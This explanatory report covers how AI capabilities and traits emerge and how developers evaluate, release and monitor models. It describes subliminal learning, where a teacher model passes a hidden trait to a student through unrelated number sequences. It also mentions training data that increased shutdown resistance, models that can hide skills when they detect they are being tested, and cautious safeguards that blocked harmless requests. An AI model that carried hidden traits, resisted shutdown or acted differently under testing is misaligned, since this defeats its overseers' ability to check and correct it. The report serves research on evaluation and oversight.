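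Most of the effects don't depend on one model. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the data, 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. Among the datasets that all three multiple-choice auditors had misjudged, 53% did. Some effects are small, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

### Subliminal learning

Even a perfect reader may be unable to tell from some datasets what a model will learn. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student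 sometimes responded enthusiastically about cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model.

One of the methods that Ye and colleagues borrowed suggests how this can work. It takes ordinary questions and answers and gives each answer a score:

log p(answer, with the trait in the instructions) − log p(answer, without it)

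Here p is the probability the teacher gives the answer. If loving cats raises the probability of some answer from 2.0% to 2.2%, the difference is about 0.1, far too small for a reader to notice. But a dataset of thousands of such answers pushes a student in the same direction thousands of times. An auditor could compute the same score to check for a trait, but only one they already suspected.

The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers can't predict what a model will learn just by reading the data, because the result also depends on how they train it. Ye and colleagues found that subliminal methods worked better for preferences than for more open-ended behaviours.

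### Traits and skills

The eight behaviours and the love of cats are traits, meaning tendencies rather than abilities. Qwen3-1.7B could presumably write a distressed apology before it was trained on the 150 examples, so they only had to make such replies more common. So few examples could hardly have taught it a new ability, such as building an exploit.

In rough terms, picking one favourite out of a hundred animals takes less than seven bits of information, which a long list of numbers could easily carry. A complex skill takes far more, unless the student has nearly learned it already. The experiments on cats and distress therefore provide little evidence that a model could acquire a new skill from unrelated data, and their miss rates don't apply to skills.

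They are more relevant to skills that a model already has but rarely shows. Ye and colleagues suspect that their datasets increased resistance to shutdown partly because the trained model engaged with questions it used to answer with disclaimers or refusals. A similar change could also raise a skill test score, even if the model had learned nothing new about the task.

Training can also improve skills outside its subject. Practice at office work made one model better at programming, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking without being trained on security data. These effects may be easier to predict than a new preference, such as a love of cats, because the tasks share steps. Developers could check this by adapting the blind test. Auditors would read samples of the training data and commit to a list of skills they expect to improve, and the developer would then test those skills and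 others not on the list. The auditors' predictions would need to beat a simple baseline, such as always predicting that programming will improve.

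## What capability evaluations before release can and cannot establish

Forecasts from small models and training data are too uncertain to settle whether a finished model is safe to release, so developers also test what the model itself can do. They often use the results of these tests, called capability evaluations, to decide who gets access and under what restrictions. Most evaluations cover abilities already identified as dangerous, so they can easily miss a by-product skill.

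### The release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card that came with the release.

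The evaluation starts from named risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that a model crosses CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Other sections of the card cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning aims or habits the developer did not intend.

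Nobody can safely test for CB-2 by building a weapon, so Anthropic relied largely on trials in which people used the model for related work. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders scored the resulting reports and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. METR and UK AISI also tested the model. After weighing the results, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2 and released it in its two forms.

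Some parts of this process could reveal a skill outside the named risks:

| Part of the evaluation | Could it reveal an unlisted skill? |
|---|---|
| Trials and tests for a named risk | Only by accident |
| General benchmarks | Yes, if the skill affects a benchmark that someone chose to run |
| Pilot use before release | Yes, if someone tries a task that needs the skill |
| Automated audit by conversation | More likely to reveal habits than abilities |
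| Interpretability tools | Possibly, if someone recognises the skill in the results |
| Outside testers | Depends on how freely they can choose their tests |

Pilot use does turn up abilities in unlisted fields. According to Anthropic's announcement, before release the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. General benchmarks can also show a jump. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released two months earlier. Robotics is not one of the risks named above, and Anthropic could see this jump only because it had a robotics test.

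### What the rules require

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's rules for such models took effect in August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The independent experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

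Measure 3.2 of the chapter requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. But the stated purpose is to improve the understanding of "the systemic risk", and the measure applies to each risk the developer has already identified. Those risks always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, drawing on examples such as privacy, discrimination and the environment.

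Suppose a model can identify anonymous authors by their writing style, and nobody has noticed. If the developer has listed privacy as a risk, open-ended testing for it could well reveal the skill. But a developer that lists only the four standard risks could test each of them thoroughly and never ask the model to identify an author. The code therefore covers unexpected skills within a listed risk but doesn't require a general search for them.

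The code sets demanding standards for the tests. Developers must try at least as hard to bring out a skill as the people likely to misuse it would, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer has searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

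That last exemption could let by-product skills go undetected. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A model with a skill that no benchmark measures could meet both conditions, and the developer could then skip the outside tests that might have found the skill.

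A developer can go further than the code requires. A model framework by METR (2025), based on the code, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and properties. Another METR outline has a separate section on exploratory evaluation and open-ended red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Its last item is the integration of findings, which matters because a surprising result is useful only if somebody can act on it.

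In the United States, three state laws focus on disclosure and checks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

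None of these summaries includes a duty to search for unlisted skills. Much therefore depends on developers' own frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies are built around thresholds for named capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework could notice that the developer skipped a test, but not that the framework lacks a test nobody thought to include. Incident reports can reveal an unlisted skill, but only after something has gone wrong.

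### Negative and positive results

A failed test shows that the model did not display the skill on those tasks, given the effort made to elicit it. The model may still contain the information the skill requires, and it may display the skill with a better prompt, after fine-tuning, or when it does not detect that it is being tested. Even a long run of failures only puts an upper bound on the model's success rate on tasks of the same kind.

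In the biology trials, for example, no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is evidence that the model could not yet help people produce a workable plan. But the passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes also mention "significant operational issues", some of which the teams attributed to the software around the model and the way it used tools. A determined group with more time could fix such problems, so the low scores apply only to the model as these teams were able to use it.

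Negative results also go out of date. A model's weights may stay the same after release while users give it new tools or let it reason for longer. For this reason, the EU code lists additional tools and more computing power during use among the grounds for updating a model's risk report.

A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, since a single genuine success shows that the model can do the task under some conditions, and later failures don't change that. The evaluator still has to check that the success was genuine, because the answer may have been in the training data, the judge may have been too lenient, or fine-tuning may have taught the skill during the test.

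In trials where people use the model, some of the skill measured may be their own. After the trials of Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but people are poor judges of what they could have done without help, and a comparison group working without the model would give better evidence. A positive result also does not establish whether the skill was a by-product of training, as the dispute over Mythos Preview's training showed.

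### Doing a task once and doing it every time

A model that succeeds once may not succeed again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in families of four close variants and tested 18 models repeatedly. The five best models scored as follows:

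| What counts as success | Five best models |
|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 96% to 98% |
| At least one of four answers in a family is right | 100% |
| All four answers are right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Much of this drop comes from multiplying success rates, as with the ten-step exploit. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time would get four in a row right 89% of the time. The gap is far larger for weaker models. One got at least one answer right in nearly every family, but all four right in only 18.6% of families.

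These rates would probably be higher on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that would make a leading model's failure surprising. More effort at elicitation also helps unevenly. Questions about images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text questions.

Evaluators should measure a model's best performance for some dangers and its reliability for others. Best performance matters when an attacker can run an exploit a hundred times and needs it to work only once. Reliability matters when a hospital depends on a model to read charts, because the model needs to be right every time. Some kinds of misuse also require reliability. A novice who gets four different laboratory protocols from a model, only one of them correct, may have no way to tell which to follow.

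### From a model's skill to its effect on people

Researchers have to test people to find out whether a model's knowledge of biology makes people more capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The two groups started with similarly little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale.

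A trial of this size can find "no significant difference" even when the model has a fairly large effect. In an invented example, 8 of 76 people succeed without a model and 15 of 77 succeed with one. The success rate almost doubles, from 11% to 19%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so it would not count as significant by the usual standard. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on novices, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

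Language models did help novices when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with others who had only ordinary internet access. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times higher. In one coding task, the average score was 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where the group without models did about as well (0.582 against 0.534).

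The two studies' results are compatible. A model can answer a written question, but it can't do the lab work, and a novice may not notice a mistake at the bench in time to ask about it. The studies also used different tasks and people, so comparing them can't show how much of the benefit disappears in the laboratory.

A developer who looked only at written tests could therefore overestimate the immediate danger from novices. But the laboratory result does not justify less caution about current models, because it applies to models more than a year older than Mythos 5.2, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that already have people who can do laboratory work.

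### The dispute over the biology threshold

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but he objects to how Anthropic reached that decision. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. If a developer doesn't specify that in advance, outsiders can't tell whether any result would have changed its decision.

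In Anthropic's defence, a fixed limit could be worse than a judgement, because no one knows how many working days saved would correspond to a real increase in the risk of a novel weapon. The trials also gave reasons for the decision beyond the scores. Participants found the model very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

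Mowshowitz worries more that this weakness may be the only obstacle left. He expects a step change at some point, once "someone will figure out a way to overcome the ways these models fail", and he doubts that the present method will catch it in advance. For example, suppose a project needs five skills, and a model is 95% reliable at four of them but only 10% reliable at judging ideas, so it completes the project 8% of the time. If its judgement alone improved to 80%, or if a human expert supplied the judgement, the success rate could rise to 65%.

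Trials like Anthropic's could detect such a jump in a finished model if the new model had better judgement. They would be less likely to predict the jump from the previous model's scores, or to detect it if users found a way around the weakness after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a similar limitation in its assessment of misalignment, which is that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

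One proposal is to add warning levels below the threshold. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* points out that Anthropic had already added protections related to CB-2 to an earlier model, Fable 5, which it judged to have crossed only CB-1. The levels would depend on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in making a weapon. In the example with five skills, a model would trigger a warning when judgement was the only bottleneck left. This would answer much of Mowshowitz's complaint about clarity, but someone would still have to list the bottlenecks correctly.

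The disagreement extends beyond biology. METR had estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold for automating research. If a threshold is vague, people can agree on a measurement and still disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

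### Restricting the first release

Since tests before release will miss some skills, a developer can first release a model to a small group of users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. He argues that open access would have given attackers previously unknown exploits for essentially all the world's software.

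Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. It later added about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries. In June 2026, it released a model of the same class to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

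The delay gives defenders time to prepare for a skill that the developer already knows about. It is less suited to discovering other skills, because organisations that join to secure software will mostly use the model for that. A group chosen for its variety, including teachers, chemists and accountants, would probably find more unexpected skills. Restricting access also makes researchers outside the group wait for a useful tool, and it may leave smaller companies exposed to flaws that a participant could have found.

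### Testing during training

Earlier testing can reveal a dangerous skill before the developer has paid for the whole training run. The EU code calls for lighter tests at "trigger points" that the developer chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new stage of development. Tests during training can also reveal skills that later fade, such as the early hide-and-seek agents' ability to count objects.

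Each round of tests takes computing power and staff time, and more rounds mean more false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a developer runs it independently at 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter test would lower that chance but would be more likely to miss a real skill. The lighter tests also don't have to meet the code's standards for elicitation, and a half-trained model may not yet follow instructions well enough to show what it can do. A reassuring result at a checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a full evaluation.

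### Monitoring after release

Users try far more tasks than any team of testers. OpenAI, for example, learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites. The EU code suggests several ways to learn from users, including collecting their feedback, rewarding people who report problems, and watching public forums for new patterns of use. It also requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could look for skills that the developer never listed.

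After release, someone may use a model's dangerous skill before the developer knows the model has it. Monitoring how people use the model also affects their privacy. Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default, and is preparing a system that would instead check prompts and answers in the customer's own storage. If a developer has let people download a model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, it can't see most of the use or take the model back.

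### Safety margins

A safety margin means treating a model as more capable than its test results suggest. For example, a developer that considers a score of 50% on a hacking test dangerous might add protections at 35%. The EU code requires a margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Its size is hard to choose because the elicitation gap can be large and differs from test to test.

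Wide safety margins inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that block certain tasks in "dual-use" fields, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests, although they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate can be well above average in some professions, since a biologist will trigger a biology filter much more often than an accountant. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

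A safety margin on a test score can't help with a skill that has no test. Blocking a whole subject can, because a filter on virology stops requests that would use undiscovered virology skills as well as known ones. But the filter doesn't cover skills in other subjects, and blocking every subject in which a model might have an unknown skill would leave very few requests it could answer.
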